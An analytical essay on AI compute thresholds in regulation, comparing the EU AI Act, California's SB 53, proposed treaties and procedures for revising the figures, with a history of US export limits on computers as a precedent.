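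A low threshold might also speed up the decline in the compute required. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers facing a long-term limit on compute might get better at using small runs, as academic laboratories already do. It also argues, however, that efficiency gains so far have mostly favoured large runs, and that capabilities could eventually stagnate if compute stopped growing.

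### Much lower limits in proposed treaties

Some researchers have proposed international agreements with limits far below any in current law. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals that include a specific figure, by Scher and colleagues, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Monitoring or licensing from | Ban above |
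|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No separate figure | 10^25 FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |

A ban at 10^24 would prohibit training another model like DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Scher and colleagues want a limit this low because they aim to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. A country that secretly broke such an agreement might do irreversible harm, so the limit needs a safety margin for cheating and for methods not yet invented. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) similarly concludes that monitoring has to cover a large amount of compute from the start or expand as efficiency improves.

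The treaty regime Barnett describes would also restrict research into better training methods and move AI chips into monitored data centres. Without limits on research, he expects compute controls will eventually become unworkable, perhaps when one consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. The EU and California mostly ask developers to test their models, manage risks and report. They let efficiency research continue, so they can't rely on a low threshold to stay effective for long. Barnett notes that comprehensive monitoring may not suit systems based on legal liability or company reports.

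A 10^24 threshold in a treaty is therefore weak evidence that the EU should require incident reports for every model above 10^24. The structure of the proposals is more useful. Three of the four require monitoring or a licence at a lower threshold and reserve the strictest rule for a higher one.

Lower thresholds are also harder to check from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can usually detect a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, unless someone deliberately hides it, but that detection becomes much harder below that size. Running at 40% of top speed for about a month, 10,000 of these chips would reach 10^25 FLOP and 1,000 would reach 10^24. Lowering a threshold tenfold can therefore extend it to models trained in facilities that look like ordinary buildings. This matters less for a company that sells its models openly, but the EU would still have many more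 declarations to check and less outside evidence to check them against.

### Keeping old and small models out

A lower threshold would also cover many old and small models. By spring 2025, about ten times as many known models had passed 10^23 FLOP as 10^25. This is the main reason Erben and colleagues regard lowering the threshold as a last resort.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold tenfold, partly because they believe training compute is growing faster than efficiency. That is true if compute grows four- to fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, but not if efficiency grows sixfold, as Epoch AI estimates, or at any of Scher's central estimates. These estimates all appeared after the study. Erben and colleagues named faster efficiency gains as one of two developments that could defeat their plan, and accepted that regulators might then have to lower the threshold. The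 newer estimates are too uncertain to prove that efficiency gains have been faster, but they make a tenfold increase harder to defend.

Legislators could apply the lower threshold only to models whose training starts after a certain date. For example, the threshold could stay at 10^25 for existing models and fall to 10^24 for those whose training starts in 2027 or later. This change would not affect Llama 3.1 405B, but it would cover a new model trained with about as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

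A date doesn't exempt new models that are small and harmless. A university that trains a model in 2027 with 10^24 FLOP, year-old methods and public data may get nothing close to a dangerous capability, yet the law would treat it like a leading company. The rule would also need to define when training starts, which is difficult for a model that its developer keeps updating. Legislators would have to add another date and threshold whenever efficiency improved enough. Erben and colleagues warn that improvements tend to come suddenly, so a fixed schedule would often be wrong.

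Lighter duties would solve more of the problem. Developers above the lower number could notify the regulator and run a short set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and only those whose models did worryingly well would take on the full duties. A small developer covered by mistake would then lose days of work rather than months. The EU would need new legislation for this. Meanwhile, Erben and colleagues suggest that officials improve the evidence by funding their own experiments on efficiency, because experiments at the scale of the leading models are too expensive for most researchers.

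The EU AI Act currently targets models that match today's best, not those of 2023, so the capability calculation is not enough to justify a lower threshold. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is better evidence for one, because it came close to the best models of its time with less than 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have covered it, along with many far less capable models. The Commission can instead designate a single model like DeepSeek's. If several appeared every year, case-by-case decisions would become slow, and a lower threshold would be easier to justify.

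## Should the numbers be frozen if pretraining stalls?

A stall in pretraining would weaken the case for raising the thresholds but would not show that the current ones are right. Freezing is easier to defend for California's 10^26 than for the EU's 10^25, mainly because nobody has good enough evidence to pick a better number. If models improve by using more compute when they answer, neither threshold will reflect the improvement, even if lawmakers change the number.

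Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, examines how a stall in pretraining would affect AI law. One reason to expect a stall is a shortage of text. By one estimate he cites, the world has about 300 trillion tokens, and leading models already use about 15 trillion. That leaves room for much larger runs, since a model with the same ratio of text to parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, trained once on all 300 trillion tokens, would take about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, or 28 times the largest known run. But Caputo also cites reports that several leading companies were disappointed with their largest pretraining runs long before they reached that limit.

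If pretraining stalled, the largest known run would still be fifty times the EU threshold. Anyone who thinks that gap is too wide would have a reason to raise the threshold even then.

Smaller companies would also keep catching up. If computing prices fall at the yearly rate Erben and colleagues cite, a company that can afford a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP today could, on the same annual budget, afford 10^25 in a little over two years and 10^26 in about ten. A threshold frozen at 10^26 would therefore leave newcomers outside the law for much longer than one frozen at 10^25.

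Even if no more developers passed the threshold, the number of covered models would keep rising, as in Epoch AI's pessimistic scenario. If the 12 developers that had passed 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025 each released two models above it every year, the total would grow by 24 a year.

### Three scenarios

Suppose a small company's newest model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, just under the EU threshold, and a leading company's took 5 × 10^26. The growth rates in the table are assumptions. The rate for post-training compute, tenfold a year, is much slower than one 2025 estimate of tenfold every four months.

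| Scenario | Small company today | After one year | After two years | Leading company after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training compute grows fourfold a year | 8 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^27 |
| Pretraining is flat; post-training starts at 1% of it and grows tenfold a year | 8.1 × 10^24 | 8.8 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^27 |
| All training compute is flat; methods become three times as efficient each year | 8 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^26 |

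#### Compute grows as before

The small company crosses both thresholds within two years. As a share of the leading company's training run, California's threshold falls from a fifth today to an eightieth, and the EU's falls to an eight-hundredth. Kumar and Manning also project that more models will cross a fixed threshold each year than the year before. Under these conditions, a freeze brings more companies under both laws every year without anyone deciding to regulate them. Lawmakers have little reason to choose a freeze unless they want that result.

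#### Pretraining is flat and post-training grows

In the first year, the small company does ten times as much post-training, but its total compute rises by only 9% because post-training was such a small share of it. In the second year, another tenfold increase in post-training takes the total past 10^25.

Both thresholds could reasonably stay the same during those two years, since the leading company's total only doubles. In the third year, post-training would be ten times as large as pretraining, bringing the small company's total to 8.8 × 10^25 and the leading company's to 5.5 × 10^27. Pressure to raise the thresholds would then quickly return.

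This scenario depends on the law counting post-training, as both the EU guidelines and SB 53 generally do. If regulators counted only pretraining, as Heim recommended in 2024, the small company would stay at 8 × 10^24 however much post-training it did. Erben and colleagues would count post-training, but would let providers skip detailed records for techniques that together use less than 20% of the total. At the end of the first year, this exemption would cover all of the small company's post-training unless the regulator asked about it. Yet extra post-training is cheapest in this early period, and may also improve a model most for the money.

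#### Compute is flat and capability rises

The small company never crosses either threshold, but after two years its model matches one that would have taken 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train at the start. A lawmaker who wants to cover a fixed level of danger would have to lower the EU threshold, and California's too if that level corresponded to less than 10^26 FLOP.

A lawmaker who wants to cover only the leaders might not need to change the threshold. The leading company has improved its methods just as much and still uses about 60 times as much compute, so compute still ranks the two companies correctly.

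That ranking fails if only the small company has the better method. If it found a technique worth a hundredfold increase in compute and the leading company didn't have it, the small company's model would be better. A threshold low enough to include that model would also include every ordinary model trained with the same amount of compute, so changing the number wouldn't solve the problem.

### The argument for a freeze

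Nobody appears to have published a case for freezing the thresholds permanently. The EU figure has stayed the same because the Commission has not acted, and California's law is only about a year old. But several writers have made arguments that could support a freeze, usually while recommending something else.

#### Predictability

Erben and colleagues write that developers need stable rules because their plans can span several years. They give the example of a provider that uses a training technique left out of the official compute count and plans to release its model without the systemic-risk duties. If the regulator adds that technique to the count before the release, the provider has to rethink its plans.

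The example is a good argument for stability, but the problem comes from a change in the counting rules, so freezing the number would not prevent it. To give developers certainty, the Commission would also have to stop revising its guidelines. It would then lose the ability to respond to new training methods when that ability matters most, as developers move away from pretraining. Erben and colleagues themselves recommend regular reviews.

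In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) objects that a threshold designed for revision offers only "procedural predictability", because companies know how the number can change but not what it will be. Carey adds that every revision is backward-looking, since regulators base it on models that already exist. A freeze would address the instability, but not Carey's deeper complaint that the figure of 10^25 does not specify which risks the law should prevent.

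#### Poor evidence for a new number

The best reason to wait is that a new threshold could be worse than the old one. Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency run from about twofold to sixtyfold, and outsiders don't know how much compute the leading models of 2026 took to train.

Carey retells an example from EU fishing policy of lawmakers turning uncertain science into a rule. The EU regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape, which experts thought would protect stocks. Experts later questioned the rule because catching mainly the larger fish had left a poorer genetic stock. The example is a warning against acting on weak evidence, but also against freezing a rule while the science is still changing.

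A freeze makes more sense where a mistaken change would take longer to reverse. The case for one is therefore stronger in California, where reversal would ordinarily take a year or more, than in the EU, where it would take about five months. California also has less to gain from changing its figure now, because so few known models are above 10^26.

#### A broad net

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends covering more models than necessary. It argues that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate AI systems well, and that a company included by mistake often faces only some extra paperwork. If that is right, a frozen threshold that gradually covers more models does little harm.

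The paper makes this argument for duties such as registering a model with the government. For rules that restrict how companies can release their models, it recommends carefully comparing costs and benefits and using criteria that regulators can adapt over time. SB 53 is closer to the first kind of law. The AI Act's duties are heavier, so including a model by mistake places a greater burden on its developer.

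A frozen threshold would be easiest to accept in a law that imposes light duties and readily allows exceptions. The AI Act, however, rarely allows exceptions, and SB 53 allows none.

#### Agreement between jurisdictions

New York's legislature also chose 10^26 in 2025. A freeze avoids making developers keep track of several thresholds, as they would have to if each state revised its number on its own schedule.

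But a freeze would also preserve the tenfold difference between California and the EU. Their thresholds will match only if one of them changes its number. The wish for common rules is therefore a reason to leave California's 10^26 alone and, if anything, to change the EU's 10^25.

### When developers keep improving an old model

A frozen threshold is also vulnerable to a problem Erben and colleagues warned about: developers can keep improving the same pretrained model with post-training that uses little compute. Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because a much lower one would overwhelm the regulator with models and still not reliably identify the best ones.

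The study used a chart of the growth in training compute since 2018 as evidence that this was not happening in 2025. The chart shows that developers were still training larger models, but not how much of the improvement in those models came from post-training that used little compute.

Some of the study's examples are less reassuring. In one, researchers used about 2% extra compute to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model on high-quality synthetic data, which raised its score on a standard mathematics test from 45% to 68%. In another, the developers of Tülu 405B, an openly documented model, trained it to prefer useful answers over less useful ones. That step took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the model's total compute, and raised its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

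The Tülu improvement was small, and Erben and colleagues note that small models trained to do well on one test seem less flexible across subjects than larger models. They also report that post-training used about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's compute but improved its reasoning far more than that share would suggest, though they warn against generalising from one model.

The study's finding now needs qualifying, because OpenAI reportedly relied on one pretrained model for 18 months. It is less clear that post-training still used little compute during that time, since developers were expanding it quickly. OpenAI therefore seems to have come close to the situation in the study for a while, but it has since pretrained a larger model.

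Whether a threshold covered the improved models depended on how much compute had gone into the model OpenAI was reusing. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, so the models built on it were above the EU threshold however little compute the improvements took. They were probably below California's threshold. While developers reuse models of this size, the EU has a practical reason to keep its threshold at 10^25.

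### Compute used after training

A stall in pretraining also gives developers a reason to spend more on inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes two ways to do this. A model can reason for longer before answering, or it can produce many answers and choose among them, for instance by majority vote. In their theory, as in earlier experiments, accuracy rises with the logarithm of inference compute, so each tenfold increase adds roughly the same number of percentage points. Reasoning can also improve results on tasks where making the model larger has stopped helping.

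Training thresholds don't count the compute a model uses to answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an ability that might take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately, but only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. If these numbers were realistic, a model could stay well below the EU's threshold and still have abilities that once required crossing California's.

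Inference can make up for training only up to a limit. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that someone running a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual compute might be unable to use most of it well. The paper adds that developers are working quickly to raise that limit.

#### Why not count inference too?

Adding inference compute to the total would cover the wrong models, because a popular chatbot would cross the EU threshold just by answering easy questions. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. At a billion such answers a day, it would reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 50 days.

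Suppose a hacker has the same model make 1,000 attempts to break into a network, using 100,000 tokens each time. Together, the attempts take 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/500,000 of the EU threshold. Adding up all of a model's inference mainly measures how popular it is.

If regulators instead counted the inference compute used for a single task, the same model would be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another, and its developer could not know in advance which duties applied. Both laws use the threshold to classify models, and a per-task count would not do that.

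*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests, as a compromise, covering systems above 10^26 FLOP of pretraining and also some systems above a lower threshold. The lower threshold would need an extra condition, such as that the developer had trained the model to reason at length, because otherwise it would simply replace the higher one. That condition would have been useful in 2024, when few models reasoned this way, but it would exclude far fewer models now.

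Erben and colleagues leave customers' inference out of the threshold because they say others adopt these techniques after the developer has finished the model. That is only partly true, since a company that runs its own chatbot can decide how long the model reasons. They do accept that combining training and inference compute might be useful in some contexts.

#### Regulating inference directly

Ansari would keep training thresholds as an initial screen and add separate rules for running models (inference). The paper assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and finds that companies already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. These assessments are mostly one person's judgement. A second reviewer checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

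The approach works best when the company running the model cooperates. Ansari finds none of the 20 methods adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove its built-in safeguards. Unlike monitoring a training run, monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy. Cloud companies would also have to check huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent automatically, whereas a training threshold involves a few large customers.

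### Should lawmakers abandon compute?

Sara Hooker rejects fixed thresholds altogether in her 2024 paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026) because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. If she is right, a fixed threshold is likely to fail whether it is raised, lowered or frozen.

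Erben and colleagues reply that regulators can keep adjusting the threshold as methods and data improve. This assumes that regulators can work out how large the adjustment should be, but the wide range of efficiency estimates suggests they currently can't. "Effective compute" is a measure that adjusts the raw count for better methods. Heim and Koessler (2024) consider it highly promising in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, but a regulator would also need a reliable efficiency estimate to calculate it.

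Heim and Koessler also think it is a mistake to argue over whether compute or capability thresholds are better, because regulators can use both. This is a better answer to Hooker, because a compute threshold that only decides which models get a closer look can be useful even if compute is a fairly poor measure of risk. Her criticism is a much bigger problem for a law like California's, in which the compute figure alone decides whether a model is covered.

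*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), the CERRE paper that criticised single-number thresholds, recommends that the AI Office reconsider the role of compute. It warns that companies and officials may put their effort into measuring compute, or getting around the threshold, instead of examining what a model can do. Amazon and Microsoft, both CERRE members, supported the project, but the authors alone are responsible for its views.

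Meyers and colleagues mention the number of users as another simple measure, one that is technology-neutral and harder to manipulate. But a regulator would learn this number only after release, and could not reliably count the users of a model that anyone can download. A threshold based on users would also miss a dangerous model with few of them. Revenue and capability tests are other possible replacements, but developers could not use either to determine before training whether a model will be dangerous.

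Meyers and colleagues do not ask the EU to drop the compute threshold immediately, but they expect it to become less important as the AI Office gains experience, because there will probably be few enough providers for officials to examine directly. Caputo expects it to become more important if pretraining stalls, because many more companies could then build leading models and officials could no longer rely on already knowing which ones to watch. The 10^25 figure would matter more than its status as a mere presumption suggests, because it gives a small office a definite cutoff.

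So far, the number of providers known to have models above 10^25 FLOP has stayed small. But Epoch AI's list leaves out capable models below the threshold, where the newcomers Caputo describes would probably appear first. If they do, the AI Office will need a simple way to sort models more than it does now, but compute will sort them less accurately.

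## Which procedure for revising a threshold works best?

The EU's procedure, the delegated act, is the best of the four compared here, although it lacks a fixed date for reviewing the figure. A delegated act takes about five months, elected politicians can block it, and the Commission can require companies to report their training compute. California's procedure takes about a year. A US president can change a figure in a day, but the next president can abolish it as quickly. A formula tied to the largest known training run would adjust fastest, but it would depend on a number that companies can keep secret.

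This ranking is based on how the procedures are designed, because none of them has yet changed a compute threshold for AI models. The closest precedent is the US export limits on fast computers, which presidents raised seven times between 1993 and 2002.

### The four procedures compared

| | Legislature, on an agency's advice (California) | Delegated act (EU) | Executive decision (US order, 2023–2025) | Automatic formula |
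|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About a year from report to new figure | About five months from a finished draft | Days or weeks | Immediate, or at the next yearly update |
| Accountability | Both houses and the governor must approve | Parliament or the Council can block the change | The president answers for it, without a vote | Lawmakers approve the formula once, but not later changes |
| Notice of the final figure | About 11 weeks | About 14 weeks | None required | None, unless updates follow a calendar |
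| Exposure to lobbying | High until the last vote | High before adoption, lower afterwards | High, and concentrated on a few officials | High while lawmakers write the formula, low afterwards |
| Resistance to selective disclosure | Weak, because the department cannot demand figures | Fairly strong, because providers must report their compute | Potentially strong, because Commerce can order companies to answer | Weak, because one company's figure sets the threshold |

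A developer wants to know before a run starts which rules will apply when it ends. Training runs typically take two to six months, according to Erben and colleagues. In both California and the EU, a developer who started a two-month run on learning the final threshold could finish before having to follow it, but a six-month run would be only about half done. California's slower procedure gives no extra notice, because legislators can rewrite a bill until September.

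Short notice is a problem mainly when lawmakers lower the threshold. But under any of the four procedures, they could apply the lower threshold only to training runs that start after they publish it.

Companies can lobby under every procedure, and over which procedure to use. To satisfy opponents of SB 53, California's lawmakers took away the Attorney General's power to update the bill's definitions. One advantage of the delegated act is that companies can no longer bargain for a slightly different number once the Commission has adopted the act.

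California also has too little information. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists what every frontier developer must publish about a new model, and training compute is not included. The list covers the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use.

### A formula tied to the largest run

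Erben and colleagues describe three methods of keeping a threshold up to date: a formula, reviews on a fixed schedule, and continuous assessment by an expert body. Their example of a formula sets the threshold one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) below the largest known training run:

threshold = largest known run ÷ 10

The largest known run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, five times the EU's and half of California's. It would rise whenever a company announced a larger run, without a draft, consultation or vote.

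Automatic adjustment works well when it is based on a reliable public statistic. California's vetoed SB 1047 tied its dollar amounts to inflation, which government statisticians measure every month. But nobody publishes an official figure for the largest training run, and outside estimates for closed models are often wrong by a factor of two. An error of that size for Grok 4 would put the threshold anywhere from 2.5 × 10^25 to 10^26, so whether Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, exceeded it would depend on the estimate used.

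#### If the largest run is secret

Suppose a company has secretly trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP. The threshold should rise to 5 × 10^26, but a regulator who knew only about Grok 4 would keep it at 5 × 10^25. The law would then cover models trained with a hundredth of the largest run's compute, although lawmakers intended the cutoff to be a tenth.

The company could also choose when to reveal its figure. If it sold a cheaper model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, announcing the large run would raise the threshold above that model's training compute and free the model from the extra duties. If it wanted to keep smaller rivals under those duties, it could withhold the figure. Erben and colleagues warn that a formula could encourage leading laboratories to disclose information strategically in this way.

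A regulator could rely on confidential reports instead, as the Commission could for models offered in the EU. But anyone could then calculate the size of the largest run by multiplying the published threshold by ten. Rounding the threshold to a power of ten would hide most of this information, but the threshold would then move only in tenfold jumps.

#### If the largest run shrinks

A formula based on the largest run to date can never lower the threshold. If better methods let developers train the next generation of leading models with only 4 × 10^25 FLOP, Grok 4's old run would still keep the threshold at 5 × 10^25, and those models would fall below it.

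If the formula counted only runs from the past year, the threshold would drop to 4 × 10^24. It would then cover the new models, but also dozens of older and weaker ones. Such a drop is plausible, since the largest known run of 2024 was smaller than the largest of 2023.

Erben and colleagues suggest basing the formula on the overall growth trend among leading models, so that it depends less on one run. If the threshold started at 5 × 10^25 when Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and grew four- to fivefold a year, it would reach between 3.6 × 10^26 and 4.9 × 10^26 by December 2026. Dividing the largest known run by ten still gives 5 × 10^25, so the two versions of the formula differ by a factor of seven to ten after 17 months. At the top of the trend's range, Grok 4 would be the only publicly known model still above the threshold.

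#### If methods improve

Erben and colleagues consider the formula's most serious flaw to be that it may miss models that reach similar capabilities with much less compute. A different formula could track efficiency instead. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose adjusting the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. They want governments to be able to halt dangerous training runs worldwide, so they aim to keep the same capabilities under control as methods improve.

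This formula could move the threshold much too far. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp matched a Grok 4 test score within three months, using about 1/130 of the compute. Cutting the EU's threshold in proportion would lower it from 10^25 to less than 10^23 on the basis of a single pair of models. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not specify which tests to use, and say regulators would need a substantial safety margin until testing improves. They also suggest regularly convening an expert panel to revise the limits, and the panel could reject an absurd result.

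### Scheduled reviews or a standing body?

With scheduled reviews, the regulator reconsiders the threshold once or twice a year after consulting industry and technical experts. In the executive summary of their study, Erben and colleagues recommend two reviews a year. Each review would consider how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, and whether training has become more efficient.

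The study's chapter on setting the threshold instead tentatively recommends continuous assessment by a dedicated body. Permanent staff could build expertise, exchange information with regulators in other countries, and follow trends that a periodic committee might miss. But such a body needs many skilled people, and companies may face changes at unexpected times.

Companies could try to manipulate either a scheduled review or a standing body. They might time a training run or an announcement around a review date, or show the standing body impressive results from models they never intend to release.

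The study's two recommendations are compatible if the standing body collects the evidence and the regulator makes decisions at scheduled reviews. The summary comes close to this by suggesting that experts should monitor developments continuously and be able to call an extra review. The EU could work this way without new legislation. The AI Office and its scientific panel could monitor developments, but the Commission would have to adopt any change by delegated act.

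But the EU could not sensibly change the figure twice a year. If a review in January led to a delegated act, the new figure would take effect around June, and the next review would start in July, before anyone could see the effects of the change. Every six-month training run would also overlap with a review, as would about a third of two-month runs.

It would be better to publish evidence twice a year and change the threshold at most once a year. Erben and colleagues mention a minimum period between changes as one way to provide stability, and an emergency procedure for unexpected breakthroughs. They also suggest publishing non-binding forecasts of future thresholds. For example, a regulator with a threshold of 10^26 might forecast a threshold of 4 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 a year later if compute keeps growing at its past rate. Developers could then plan for the change, although the forecast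 would mislead them if growth had already slowed.

A fixed review date would help the EU most, because the Commission has no deadline for updating its compute threshold. California already has a fixed date, but its Department of Technology can only advise.

### The US limits on computer exports

In the 1990s, the United States required a licence to export fast computers to countries such as China and Russia, because the machines could help design nuclear and other weapons. The limit was a speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a history for Congress, trace it from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 1,500 in 1994. From 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country. For civilian buyers in China, Russia and similar countries, it rose as follows:

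| Announced or in force | Limit (MTOPS) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8× |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6× |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4× |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0× |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2× |

Without these increases, the rule would have covered ordinary office equipment. Most new desktop computers in 2004 had speeds of 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence under the 1996 limit. Presidents left the limit unchanged for more than three years, then raised it 27-fold in two and a half years, which shows that an executive can keep updating a threshold when it wants to.

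#### How presidents justified the increases

A 1997 law required the president to send Congress a written justification for changes to these controls. Each report had to address whether other countries already sold computers between the old and new limits, every military use for such computers, and how those uses would affect US security. Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), checked the reports.

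GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) concluded that both of that year's reports covered only some military uses and did not explain how those uses would affect national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found the January 2001 increase inadequately justified for similar reasons. The next president raised the limit again a year later.

The 2002 increase began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. The administration then told Congress that Intel Itanium servers with 32 processors and a speed of about 190,000 MTOPS would be widely available by early 2002, and named ten manufacturers. GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server and that some of the others had no plans to make one.

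Commerce officials had not formally studied foreign suppliers because, they said, industry had made its case informally. Senior officials added that the department lacked the resources for such studies. The old limit was also not blocking much trade. In 2001 Commerce received 16 applications to export computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15.

Defense officials told GAO that they had based the new limit on the market and on what they thought the government could still control, not on military uses. Yet in 2001 a nuclear security agency within the Department of Energy had concluded that computers at or above 10,000 MTOPS, one-nineteenth of the new limit, would be of significant use to China's weapons designers.

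The administration may still have been right to raise the limit. Commerce said it had reviewed the question thoroughly and consulted other agencies. The State Department acknowledged gaps in the report but argued that the controls no longer worked, because buyers could link many slower computers together. GAO had itself reported in 2000 that linking computers not subject to the controls could provide 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit was 28,000. In 2002 GAO replied that such clusters were harder to operate, and cited a Defense Department analysis that found them less capable than a single fast machine.

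#### What carries over to AI

Requiring officials to give reasons does little if bad reasons have no consequences. The president had to send Congress a report, but the increase did not depend on the report's quality. GAO eventually suggested that Congress consider requiring full compliance with the law before any further change. The EU is better protected, because Parliament or the Council can reject a poorly justified delegated act. In California, the risk is instead that the department writes a good report and the Legislature ignores it.

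The regulator also needs its own information. Commerce relied on the industry that wanted the change, and ten phone calls would have disproved its claim about ten manufacturers. The gap between what companies and officials know is even wider for AI training runs, so an agency that cannot demand compute figures depends on the industry in a similar way.

The export limits also show the risk of tying a threshold to the leading products. Each increase kept the number of controlled computers manageable, but officials gradually stopped asking which speeds were dangerous. The same could happen if the EU raised its threshold every time the largest training runs grew.

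Replacing the measure was much harder than raising the number. A Stanford University study for the government concluded in 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls. President Clinton wanted to end the controls in January 2001, but the 1997 law required him to keep them, and the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repeal in 2003. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, did not adopt a new measure until December 2005.

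California's expert group on frontier models advised that policymakers should have ways to update the threshold numbers and "to change the metrics altogether", as quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. California's procedure is clearly better than the EU's in only one respect, which is that the Legislature can replace compute with any other test, while the European Commission can probably only add a test alongside it.

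#### What does not carry over

Export officials could work out a computer's speed from its design, much of which the manufacturer had to publish to sell the machine. But only the developer of an AI model knows for certain how much compute it used in training, so selective disclosure is a bigger problem for AI thresholds.

Linking computers together undermined the export limits because those limits applied to one machine at a time. Linking them does not get around a training threshold, which counts the operations on all the chips in a run.

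Foreign competition also gives the European Commission less reason to raise its threshold than US officials had to raise their limit on computer exports. Once foreign machines became available, a Japanese company might supply China with a computer that the United States refused to sell. The EU's threshold applies to every model offered in Europe, wherever the developer is based, so a European company doesn't lose customers at home to a foreign rival with an exempt model of the same size.
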